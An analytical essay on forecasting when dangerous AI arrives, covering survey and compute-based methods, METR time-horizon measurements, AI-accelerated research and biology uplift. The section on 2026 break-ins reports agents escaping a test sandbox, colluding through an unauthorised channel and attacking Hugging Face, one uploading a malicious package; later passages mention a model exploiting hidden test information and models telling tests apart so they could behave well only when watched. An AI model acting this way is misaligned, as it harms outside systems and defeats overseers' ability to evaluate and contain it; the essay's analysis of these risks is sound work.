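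The 2026 figures start at 25%, so anyone who wants the date for a 5% or 10% chance has to guess the shape of the curve below that. Early published figures also need checking. *Introducing LEAP* (2025), which launched the institute's panel, reported a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but the panelists had estimated what share of the panel would choose that description. The institute corrected its wording after critics objected.

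Predictions of recent AI progress have not so far shown which group of forecasters to trust. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a hard programming test to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The report notes that a model scored 33% soon after the survey closed, although the test's questions change over time. A different group did better on 2025 benchmarks, with a combined forecast that AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes as about right. That group's median date for AI better than people at every cognitive task was 2030. But when Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared members who expected such AI by 2030 with those who expected it later, the two sides had agreed about the next year's test scores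 and did about equally well.

Several early dates have now passed. Turchin lists a 2007 poll that gave a 7% chance by 2020 and a 2009 poll that gave 10% by the same year. The 2012–13 and 2016 surveys gave a 10% chance by 2022 and 2025 respectively. All four forecasts concern the same event, so together they are little more evidence of error than one unlikely event not happening.

### Computing power and the brain

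The hardware method assumes that, with the right program, a computer could do what a brain does if it performed as many operations per second. Turchin takes a range of published estimates for the brain from Katja Grace, which runs from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ operations per second, with a median of roughly 1 to 30 × 10¹⁶. He argues that a cautious planner should use the lowest tenth of the estimates, but he picks 10¹⁶, which is at the bottom of the median range and more than 300 times the lowest estimate.

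Computers had already passed his threshold. The American supercomputer Summit ran at 2 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, and five NVIDIA machines, costing $2 million in total, could reach 10¹⁶ on deep-learning work. He therefore lists the date in his summary table as "now, as of 2017".

AGI didn't follow, mainly because the comparison covers the computing power needed to run a mind, not to produce one. Turchin puts a child's experience at about 100,000 hours. A brain doing 10¹⁶ operations per second would perform 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations in that time. Summit would have needed about seven months to do the same, or two weeks at the higher speed it reached on deep learning. Even then, it would have needed a program that learned from experience as efficiently as a child, and nobody knew how to write one. Turchin accepts that a brain-sized machine would need a long education, and concludes that algorithms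 had become the main limit. If so, the hardware method shows only that one obstacle had gone and can't give a date for AGI.

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, improved on this in a 2020 draft report on "biological anchors". She estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI. Her lowest anchor was the computation a brain performs in one human lifetime, about 10²⁴ operations, which she adjusted upwards. Her highest was all the computation that nervous systems performed during evolution, about 10⁴¹. The anchors in between were estimates for training neural networks of roughly the brain's size. She weighted the anchors, then projected when someone would be able and willing to pay for that much computation as hardware got cheaper, algorithms improved and budgets grew. Her median date was around 2050.

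Cotra's forecast gave a probability for every year, including the early ones, and let critics dispute each assumption separately. The assumption that has aged worst is that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated a halving about every eight months. Over six years, the slower rate cuts the computation needed about fivefold and the faster one about 500-fold. In 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040.

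*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review largely drafted by AI models under human direction, puts the central estimates of such forecasting models in the 2030s. The anchors are still hard to test. Google's language model PaLM took more than 10²⁴ operations to train in 2022 and was not transformative, so the bare lifetime figure was too low for the methods of the time. Most of the range between the lowest and highest anchors, which spans 17 powers of ten, remains untested.

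Turchin's 2021 update also includes an estimate by the writer Gwern Branwen that human-level language ability would take about 2.2 million times the computation used for GPT-3. If the computation used in the largest training runs kept doubling every 3.4 months, it would reach that amount in 2027, which Gwern found a little unlikely. Turchin adds that such a run would have cost more than a trillion dollars at 2021 prices and might become affordable only in the 2030s.

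### Trends in neural networks

Turchin also extrapolated the growth in neural networks' size. He treated a network's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, as roughly equivalent to synapses, of which an adult brain has 100 to 500 trillion. Google's largest network grew from one billion parameters in 2012 to 130 billion in 2016. At that rate, a network would reach 100 trillion parameters around 2024.

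By October 2021 the largest language model on his updated list had 530 billion parameters, about 190 times fewer than 100 trillion. He noted that image-recognition networks had grown more slowly and would not reach that size until the mid-2030s. No developer is publicly known to have trained a 100-trillion-parameter model by 2024, though the leading companies had stopped publishing sizes. Size was also a poor guide to ability. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, outperformed DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher because it was trained on far more text.

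His forecast based on the number of artificial neurons was less accurate. IBM had gone from 256 artificial neurons to 64 million in six years and projected ten billion by 2020. From this, Turchin estimated that the number could reach 100 billion, the size of a human brain, as early as 2021. His updated discussion of network size omits this estimate.

For training data, Turchin used the same 100,000 hours of childhood, which comes to about ten billion images at 30 frames a second. The largest image collection in his sources had 375 million and was doubling every eight months, so he expected ten billion in 2021 or 2022. This was a decent forecast of the data, since the public collection LAION-5B had nearly six billion images in 2022, but a poor forecast of human-level AI. Turchin cited as support another extrapolation, which predicted near-perfect image recognition at a million hours of video.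 He called that figure "surprisingly similar" to his 100,000 hours, although it is ten times as large.

He expected test scores to reach human level in the 2020s, perhaps by 2023, and his summary table gives 2022 as the earliest date for powerful AI on this measure. The tests he rechecked in 2021 had gone in different directions:

- On ImageNet, a test of recognising objects in photographs, the error rate had fallen from 7.8% in 2015 to 1.2% in 2020, well past human level. Turchin wrote that the halving had generally continued. These figures imply a halving every 1.85 years, though, against the 1.3 years he used in 2018, and the record had not improved since early 2020.
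- Machine translation between English and French had risen from 41 to 46 points on a standard scale between 2017 and 2021, almost exactly on his line. Continuing at that pace would have brought it to the professional level of 50 in about 2024.
- On a reading test, his 2018 text has machines at 95 against a human average of 91, while his 2021 text has machines at 90.9 and people at 93. The two sets of figures can't come from the same version of the test, and the choice decides whether machines had already passed people.

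His general expectation that machines would match people in many areas during the 2020s has held up well. But he was wrong to infer that a machine that matched people on a test would match them overall. The networks of 2017 that beat people at naming objects could do little else.

Turchin also compared 2017 with 1939, when Einstein's letter warned Roosevelt about nuclear weapons. The first bomb followed six years later, so he expected military AI and perhaps self-improving AI in the early 2020s. The comparison relies on a single case that favors a short forecast, because physicists in 1939 already knew which reaction they needed, while AI researchers in 2017 had no equivalent knowledge. No AI was improving itself without people by the early 2020s.

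### Curves that reach infinity

Some historical trends grow faster than exponentially. With ordinary exponential growth, a quantity *N* grows at a constant percentage rate, so each doubling takes the same time and *N* is finite at every date. With hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate itself rises in proportion to *N*:

d*N*/d*t* = *kN*², which gives *N* = 1/(*k*(*T* − *t*)).

Here *T* is a fixed date that depends on the starting size and *k*. As *t* approaches *T*, the denominator shrinks to zero and *N* goes to infinity. Each doubling takes half the time remaining. If *T* is 64 years away, the first doubling takes 32 years, the second 16 and the third eight, so infinitely many doublings fit into 64 years.

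In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to about two thousand years of world population:

*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99.

The formula predicts that the world's population will become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. For 1960 it gives 2.8 billion people, close to the true figure of three billion. For 2020 it gives about 27 billion, more than three times the true figure. On 13 November 2026 the world had a little over eight billion people.

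According to the sociologist Andrey Korotayev, the curve once worked because more people produce more inventions, and more inventions allow the land to support more people. If the rate of invention depends on both the population and the existing stock of technology, and population keeps pace with technology, then the population's growth rate is proportional to the square of its size. Population stopped keeping pace in the 1960s, which Turchin attributes to a limit on how fast humans can reproduce. In 2018 Korotayev reviewed several such forecasts and found that they converge on 2027–2029. He concluded that this marks the end of the old trends and the start of a slowdown. That seems right, because no physical population can become infinite. The formula must stop working by the date when it predicts an infinite population, and it may stop decades earlier.

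Turchin suggests that growth might still look hyperbolic if we counted computers as part of the population. The idea has some merit, because machines that do research could restore the feedback loop between inventors and inventions, and people can build machines much faster than they can raise children. But the loop would return only once AI could do the research, so we can't use the old curve to predict when that will be.

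Curves based on historical turning points are even more flexible. The physicist Alexander Panov proposed that each technological epoch is 2.67 times shorter than the one before. If the latest epoch lasted *d* years, all the remaining ones together last *d*/1.67 years. Using 1830 and 1950 as turning points, Turchin calculates that the curve reaches infinity in 2021. He then uses 1991 (the end of the Cold War) and 2012 (the start of the neural-network boom) instead, and gets 2024.6. Replacing 2012 with 2015 would have given 2029.4. In 2021 he remarked that apart from the Covid pandemic he saw no sign of history speeding up.

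His summary gives 2025 as the earliest date from hyperbolic curves. This is the average of just two numbers, 2021 from Panov's curve and 2030 from one by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber.

### Dating AI from the age of AI research

In 1993 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a way to predict how long something will last from nothing but its age. Suppose we observe a process at a random moment in its life. The fraction of its life that is already over is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. If its age is *A*, it will end within *t* more years only if that fraction is at least *A*/(*A* + *t*). The chance of this is

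1 − *A*/(*A* + *t*) = *t*/(*t* + *A*).

Turchin dates AI research from 1951, which made it 67 years old in 2018. The rule gives it a 5% chance of reaching its goal within about 3.5 years, 10% within 7.4 years and 50% within 67 years, by 2085. The chance over the eight years to December 2026 is about 11%, so not reaching the goal in that time is little evidence against the rule. The rule would be hard to disprove, because its median date is always as far in the future as the starting point is in the past. Someone applying it in 2026 would get a median of 2101.

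The result depends on which process one measures. If we start with the deep-learning boom of 2012, the process is six years old in 2018, its median end date is 2024, and it has a 5% chance of ending in less than four months. The rule also predicts only when the research will end, which could happen because people give up.

Turchin noticed that the 2085 estimate doesn't account for the growing number of researchers. The field had grown about tenfold, so he divided 67 years by ten and got roughly seven years, which gives 2025. We can test this by applying Gott's rule to total research effort instead of years. The chance then reaches 50% when future effort equals all past effort. If the number of researchers had been constant for 67 years, then jumped tenfold and stayed there, this would take 6.7 years, as Turchin says.

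But Turchin's own figures describe steady exponential growth of about tenfold per decade. At that rate, the number of researchers and their total effort both double about every three years. (His 2021 text says 2.2 years, which doesn't match tenfold growth in a decade.) The median then becomes 2021, and the chance of success by the end of 2026 is 84%. This calculation is more consistent with his figures, but its result is more extreme than his and fits events less well. The most likely fault is the assumption that every year of a researcher's work has an equal chance of producing the missing idea. Turchin mentions diminishing returns, since nobody can read all the new papers or test all the ideas.

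In 2021 he applied the same reasoning to the people who ask when AI will arrive. He estimated that the number of people interested in such arguments doubles every five to ten years, so a typical member of this group should live about a decade before the end. He admits that the end could equally be some other global catastrophe.

### How independent the methods are

Turchin concedes that his methods are only partly independent, because people who answer surveys can see the technological trends. His dates also don't all mark the same thing. His summary table has a column for the date when cumulative probability reaches 5%, but only the survey gives such a date.

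| Method | Earliest date in 2018 | What the date marks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 2021 | 5% probability | Passed, which says little |
| Brain-scale hardware | 2017 | Hardware reaches a brain estimate | Reached, without AGI |
| Test scores | 2022 | A trend reaches human level | True of some tests |
| Neuron count | 2021 | A trend reaches brain size | Omitted from the 2021 update |
| Nuclear analogy | 2022 | One past case repeats itself | No self-improving AI |
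| Hyperbolic curves | 2025 | Average of two dates | No singularity |
| Age of research, adjusted | 2025 | 50% probability | Machines still could not do every task |

The date when a trend line crosses the human level is a central estimate. If that date were as likely to be too early as too late, the 5% date would fall years before it, but the 5% date could fall much later if the trend measures the wrong thing. So the methods may not agree on a probability even though their dates, 2021, 2022 and 2025, are close together.

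The methods also draw on the same AI boom. Money spent on AI after 2012 paid for larger computers, networks and datasets, and attracted the researchers whose numbers Turchin uses to adjust Gott's rule. Even the hyperbolic curve has the neural-network boom as one of its turning points. If *n* forecasts have equally large errors and each pair of errors has a correlation of *r*, their average is as accurate as the average of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent forecasts. With a correlation of 0.8, seven forecasts are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

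The dates agree partly because Turchin chose between results. The price of a given amount of computation, which showed slower hardware progress, pointed to AGI after 2035, but Turchin argued that it was the wrong measure. He had reasons for this and for replacing Gott's 2085 with 2025, but he looked much harder for reasons to doubt the late dates than the early ones.

The same caution applies to the recent shift towards earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues think the shift is stronger evidence because surveys, prediction markets and computing models all show it. Yet survey respondents, forecasters and modellers all saw ChatGPT appear, and a shared surprise would move their estimates in the same direction whether or not they had interpreted it correctly. Sarma and colleagues also point out that there are no resolved AGI forecasts to calibrate against, so nobody can yet measure how much the methods'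 errors overlap.

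## Dates from tests of what AI systems can do

To estimate when AI that acts independently will arrive, forecasters now rely more on tests of what AI systems can do than on inputs such as computing power and network size. Above all, they use the length of the tasks a system can finish without help. This only partly avoids Turchin's mistake of inferring overall ability from scores on narrow skills such as image recognition, because nearly all the tasks are software work.

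### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests whether AI models can act independently in dangerous ways. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's method. METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, an average that is distorted less by one very slow person than the ordinary mean is. When METR has no reliable timings, it mostly uses an expert's estimate.

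METR then runs an AI agent on each task six times. Agents fail more often as tasks get longer, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which we can write as

chance of success = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ).

Here *t* is the time a person needs, and *k* sets how sharply success falls as tasks lengthen. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the chance is 80%. METR first estimated that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its estimate of the 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. Together, the two horizons imply that *k* is about 0.8. The same curve would put GPT-5's 99% horizon at about half a minute, but METR doesn't publish 99% figures because measuring them would take many more very short tasks.

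A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying unnoticed would therefore help an agent less than a 50% success rate suggests, because all six attempts failed on about a third of these tasks.

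METR adds that its tasks suit a newcomer to the project. A professional who knows the code would often finish sooner. The tasks are also cleaner than most paid work, with clear instructions and a result a program can check.

### The values in 2026

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists the 50% horizon as 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew 180-fold in 35 months, doubling about every 4.7 months. METR had earlier estimated that the horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019, and in January 2026 it estimated a doubling every 4.3 months since 2023.

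The 12-hour figure is rough, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. To put an upper limit on its estimate of a model's ability, METR needs some tasks that the model can't do, and Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest in the set. METR (2026) had just enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 of the 228 took people eight hours or more. In May, when it added an early result for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

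An outside analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowed for uncertainty in the human timings and for people's failed attempts, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if METR's human times are off by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons could be 2.3 times too high or too low. Another outside analysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), found that tasks lasting between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The leading models passed through the 2-to-30-minute range in roughly 2023 and 2024, so a trend line fitted through those years probably includes some gains that took little improvement in ability.

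METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and included much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker where a task calls for judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

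### Working out a date

If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, then

time to reach a target = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current horizon).

A month of a person's working time is about 167 hours. To reach tasks of that length from 12 hours, the horizon has to grow 13.9-fold, which takes 3.8 doublings. At four months per doubling, that would take 15 months from February 2026, until May 2027. At seven months per doubling, it would take until April 2028.

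Requiring 80% success instead of 50% makes the date later. If the ratio between Opus 4.6's 50% and 80% horizons is the same as GPT-5's, its 80% horizon is about 2.2 hours, and reaching a month takes about 2.5 more doublings than it does at 50%. Raising the target to a year's work (2,000 hours) makes the date later still.

| Target | Success rate | Doublings needed | Date at 4 months each | Date at 7 months each |
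|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work | 50% | 3.8 | May 2027 | April 2028 |
| One month of work | 80% | 6.3 | March 2028 | September 2029 |
| One year of work | 50% | 7.4 | July 2028 | May 2030 |
| One year of work | 80% | 9.8 | May 2029 | October 2031 |

The dates span more than four years, even without allowing for noise in the starting point. If the true horizon in February was 5 hours, the first date in the table moves to October 2027. If it was 66 hours, AI passed the one-month mark in July 2026.

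The doubling time may not stay fixed either. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, put growth at about tenfold a year but predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer rapidly increase the share of computing they spend on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). If AI speeds up AI research, the doublings could instead get shorter. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the strictest target in the table arrives in spring 2028, more than a year sooner. The formula reaches infinity in mid-2029, as von Foerster's population curve does in 2026. METR found that a steady exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a curve of that kind.

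A month-long software project is a stand-in for the sustained, many-step work that an AI would need to do to cause a catastrophe by itself, but nobody has shown that danger starts at that length or any other. A target nearer to a year seems more realistic, since the AI would also have to get money and equipment and deal with people trying to stop it. How reliable it would have to be depends on whether it could survive a failure. If people would shut it down after its first mistake, it would need a success rate far above 80%.

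### How much AI research AI does

The self-improving AI that Turchin considered most important would have to do AI research. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its Claude models had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings from Anthropic's own models, so it isn't independent. It also doesn't measure how much AI sped up the work. If AI did 26% of a fixed amount of work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the work would go at most 1/0.74 = 1.35 times as fast.

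METR tried to measure the speed directly and got a larger number. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises the findings, which METR's researchers published on 5 November after spending 11 weeks at Anthropic. METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. If both this estimate and Anthropic's 26% are about right, most of the gain comes from AI helping with work that people still lead. Anthropic's staff told METR much the same.

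The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. But the scores behind the estimate come from tasks that are easy to check, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most useful. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought the report was missing too much. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of its conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that AI made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

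OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text it hasn't seen. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and the newest models below 0.8. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power and data, would suggest a slowdown instead.

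The sevenfold figure is less dramatic than it sounds because it compares recent progress with a period of very little improvement. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. OpenAI's progress in those years came mostly from later stages of training. Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve was an artefact of measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts this. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI credits the 2026 drop mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation. The loss data are therefore good evidence that progress sped up, but much weaker evidence that AI caused it.

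Tests of AI working alone give more modest results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents managed 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but only 25% of the work of writing the code that serves models to users. METR (2026) compared agents with people in a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model, where each 1% gain costs roughly $2,500 in human labour. Agents were more cost-effective than people only on budgets up to, at most, $3,000. Beyond that, they ran out of ideas sooner than people did. METR concluded that unaided agents were not having a dramatic effect on progress in this contest, though people working with agents might be.

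### The break-ins of 2026

Time horizons measure what agents can do on tasks they are given. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents went beyond their task during a cybersecurity test, escaping their isolated environment and breaking into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated with another nonprofit, Redwood Research, and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* describes the attack as coordinated and lasting several days. The agents mainly seemed to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

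*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

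The Hugging Face attack is the stronger evidence that AI systems can act independently. Anthropic's models did roughly what their testers had asked, but in the wrong place. OpenAI's agents found a way to organise themselves on a large scale, kept going for days and attacked a company that was not part of the test. Yudkowsky's critics can no longer say that such behaviour exists only in thought experiments.

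Neither case meets the definition of dangerous AI, since break-ins at companies fall far short of a global catastrophe. The agents were only trying to do well on tests that their developers had set up and paid for. The incidents don't show that the agents could have kept running after people noticed them, obtained their own money and computing power, or gained control of something that very many lives depend on. But they do show that a developer can't count on isolation to keep a capable agent inside a test, so protection depends more on what agents are unable to do.

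### How a developer argues that a model is not yet dangerous

To argue that a model is below a danger level, a developer first works out which abilities a catastrophe would require, then tests the model for them. If causing the catastrophe takes five abilities and the model clearly lacks one, the model can't cause it alone.

The tests are valid only if the developer tries hard to get the model's best performance, which researchers call elicitation. Elicitation means giving the model good tools, clear instructions and enough computing time, and often training it further on similar tasks. METR tunes its agents on a small set of practice tasks before the real test and checks afterwards that they didn't run out of computing budget.

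Finally, the developer needs a margin, because users will find better ways to run the model and its successors will be stronger. Suppose models become dangerous at a one-month horizon, and horizons double every four months. With three months between tests, horizons will grow by a factor of 1.7. The measurement could also be too low by a factor of 5.5, as the upper limit for Opus 4.6 suggests. Allowing for both, a developer should treat any model that measures above about 18 hours as possibly dangerous before the next test. With six months between tests, the limit falls to 11 hours, which Opus 4.6 would already exceed.

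Passing a test is usually stronger evidence than failing it, because a model that completes a task without cheating can do that task, while one that fails may lack the ability or may have had poor tools, refused, run out of budget or held back on purpose. If a developer thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack an ability, and that it would pass 70% of the time with the ability and 2% of the time without it, a pass raises the chance that the model has the ability to 97%, but a fail lowers it only to 23%. A pass counts for less if the model may have found the answers, and METR has caught an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly using hidden information in tests. METR also checks for cheating in its own time-horizon runs.

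Failures are harder to interpret when models can recognise tests. According to METR's *Notes*, researchers reported in November 2026 that recent models are increasingly able to tell tests of their alignment from tests of their ability, often because the setting looks fake. Such a model could behave well on the tests that affect whether it is released.

Anthropic's argument about automated research shows how quickly such a case can become outdated. Anthropic argued in a February 2026 risk report that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and did not think it adequately supported that conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the case relied substantially on evidence Anthropic had not published. A LessWrong post by wunan relays a related criticism that, in one Anthropic system card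 (the report that accompanies a new model), the scores on all the tests of AI research were close to the maximum. Tests with scores that high can no longer help show that the model is safe, because they don't show that it lacks the ability being tested.

In August Anthropic said that its models had still not reached the threshold it had set for itself, which Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes as two years of progress in one. METR's finding of roughly doubled speed came less than three months later. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The lower end of METR's range, 1.3 times, would put Anthropic well below it, but the estimate of roughly double leaves Anthropic no margin.

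### Forecasts built on these measurements

METR's November report led several forecasters to move their dates earlier. Mother Jones quotes Daniel Kokotajlo as expecting an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, in 2027 "after all". Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's board and was speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Mother Jones adds that most people in the AI safety community still expect such extreme risks in a few years, not months.

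In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, which is lower than the AI Futures Project's estimate. He would be surprised if nothing close to full automation existed by the end of 2028. These forecasters seldom state when they think the chance will reach 5% or 10%, but we can work it out. If the chance for 2027 is 40% and spread evenly over the year, it reaches 5% in mid-February and 10% at the end of March. Even a forecaster who gave 2027 only a 10% chance would reach 5% by the middle of the year. If AI that automates AI research counts as dangerous, Turchin's deadline is now close on any of these views.

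A calculation made before the report gives a later date. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR used a simple model with eight parameters to predict that AI would do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. That date is a central estimate, so the early percentiles would fall some years sooner.

The record of such forecasts is mixed. Using data up to April 2026, one group predicted that models answering without written reasoning would pass a 7-minute horizon by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released later in 2026, probably already has a horizon of 15 to 40 minutes. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR found a factor of about 2. But a commenter on tdo's post read the original *AI 2027* curve as predicting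 an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, and GPT-5 had reached only 25 minutes that August.

### The case for a slower arrival

The best-known argument against these dates is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products, and adopting those products, and argue that each step has its own speed limit. Companies and governments adopt new technology slowly where errors have serious consequences, and many improvements come only from experience in the real world. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, and they doubt that AI systems with high test scores will be comparably useful or powerful.

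Data from inside AI companies support the last point. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with figures on real work at OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models everyday tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. METR's staff found that software maintainers would reject about half of recent AI agents' code changes that pass a popular automatic test. Kapoor welcomed METR's move to open-ended tasks in November and said he wasn't surprised that models fell short on them.

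A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if it stays constant, it delays every date in the table by 20 months at the faster pace and about three years at the slower one. Naam thinks the gap is widening, which would delay them more, but OpenAI's success rates suggest it may not be. If the curve for real work is as steep as GPT-5's curve on METR's tasks, a rise from 23% to 46% in seven months means the 50% horizon doubled about every four months, as fast as METR's. The gap between tests and real work at 50% success may therefore be large but constant, while reliability improves more slowly.

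Progress may not have sped up everywhere. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three of four measures around the time reasoning models arrived. The fourth was a coding test that allows a model only five submissions and no outside tools, and companies had not aimed their recent training at that kind of test. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania says that people who see AI as a normal technology prefer to watch markets, while their opponents listen to people in the industry. Markets are a poor guide to whether a catastrophe will come soon, though, because investors gain little by preparing for one that would make their money worthless.

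Slow adoption is a good reason to expect AI to change hospitals, offices and government gradually. It is less reassuring about dangerous AI, which can do harm before any customer adopts it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test, and AI companies, which use their own models for research, are the fastest adopters. Narayanan and Kapoor's view would still apply to AI research if that research depends on slow experiments or on the kind of judgment that METR found lacking.

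Someone who finds the slow case convincing should still account for the chance that it is wrong. Suppose she gives it a 90% chance of being right, in which case nothing dangerous arrives in 2027, and gives the remaining 10% to a view on which automated AI research has a 50% chance of arriving that year. Her overall probability that automated AI research arrives in 2027 is then 5%.

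## Whether AI helps people misuse biology

An AI can be dangerous by making a person better at misusing biology, even if it can't work alone for a month or escape from a test. Forecasters therefore need to know how much better it makes that person, which is called uplift, and they can learn little about this from tests of software work.

### What uplift compares

An uplift figure means little unless we know who gets the help, what they would use without the AI, what they are trying to do and which AI they have. Most studies compare people who have AI and the internet with people who have only the internet. Participants give written answers in some studies, work on a computer in others, and work in a laboratory in a few. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) warns against comparing figures directly across these settings.

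They also expect uplift to depend on the user. Someone with basic university biology may gain more than a novice, because they can ask more precise questions and notice bad answers. A specialist mostly gains speed and help with troubleshooting. A state laboratory may gain little relative to what it could already do, but even a small gain could matter more there, with staff and equipment available to use it.

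Researchers also express uplift in different ways. If a share *p*₀ of people succeed without AI and a share *p*₁ succeed with it, the simplest measure is the ratio *p*₁/*p*₀. Some studies instead use the odds ratio, which divides the odds of success with AI, *p*₁/(1 − *p*₁), by the odds without it, *p*₀/(1 − *p*₀). The odds ratio is larger than *p*₁/*p*₀ whenever AI helps. Neither measure shows how common success is, since a fivefold ratio could mean a rise from 10% to 50% or from one in a million to five in a million.

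### Tacit knowledge

Much of the disagreement is about tacit knowledge, which is skill that is hard to write down because it comes from practice. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera compares biology to plumbing and surgery, which people learn by watching someone experienced and failing many times. Students sometimes need more than 50 attempts to move a small amount of liquid accurately. If such skills are the main obstacle, an AI that explains procedures well doesn't do much to help people misuse biology.

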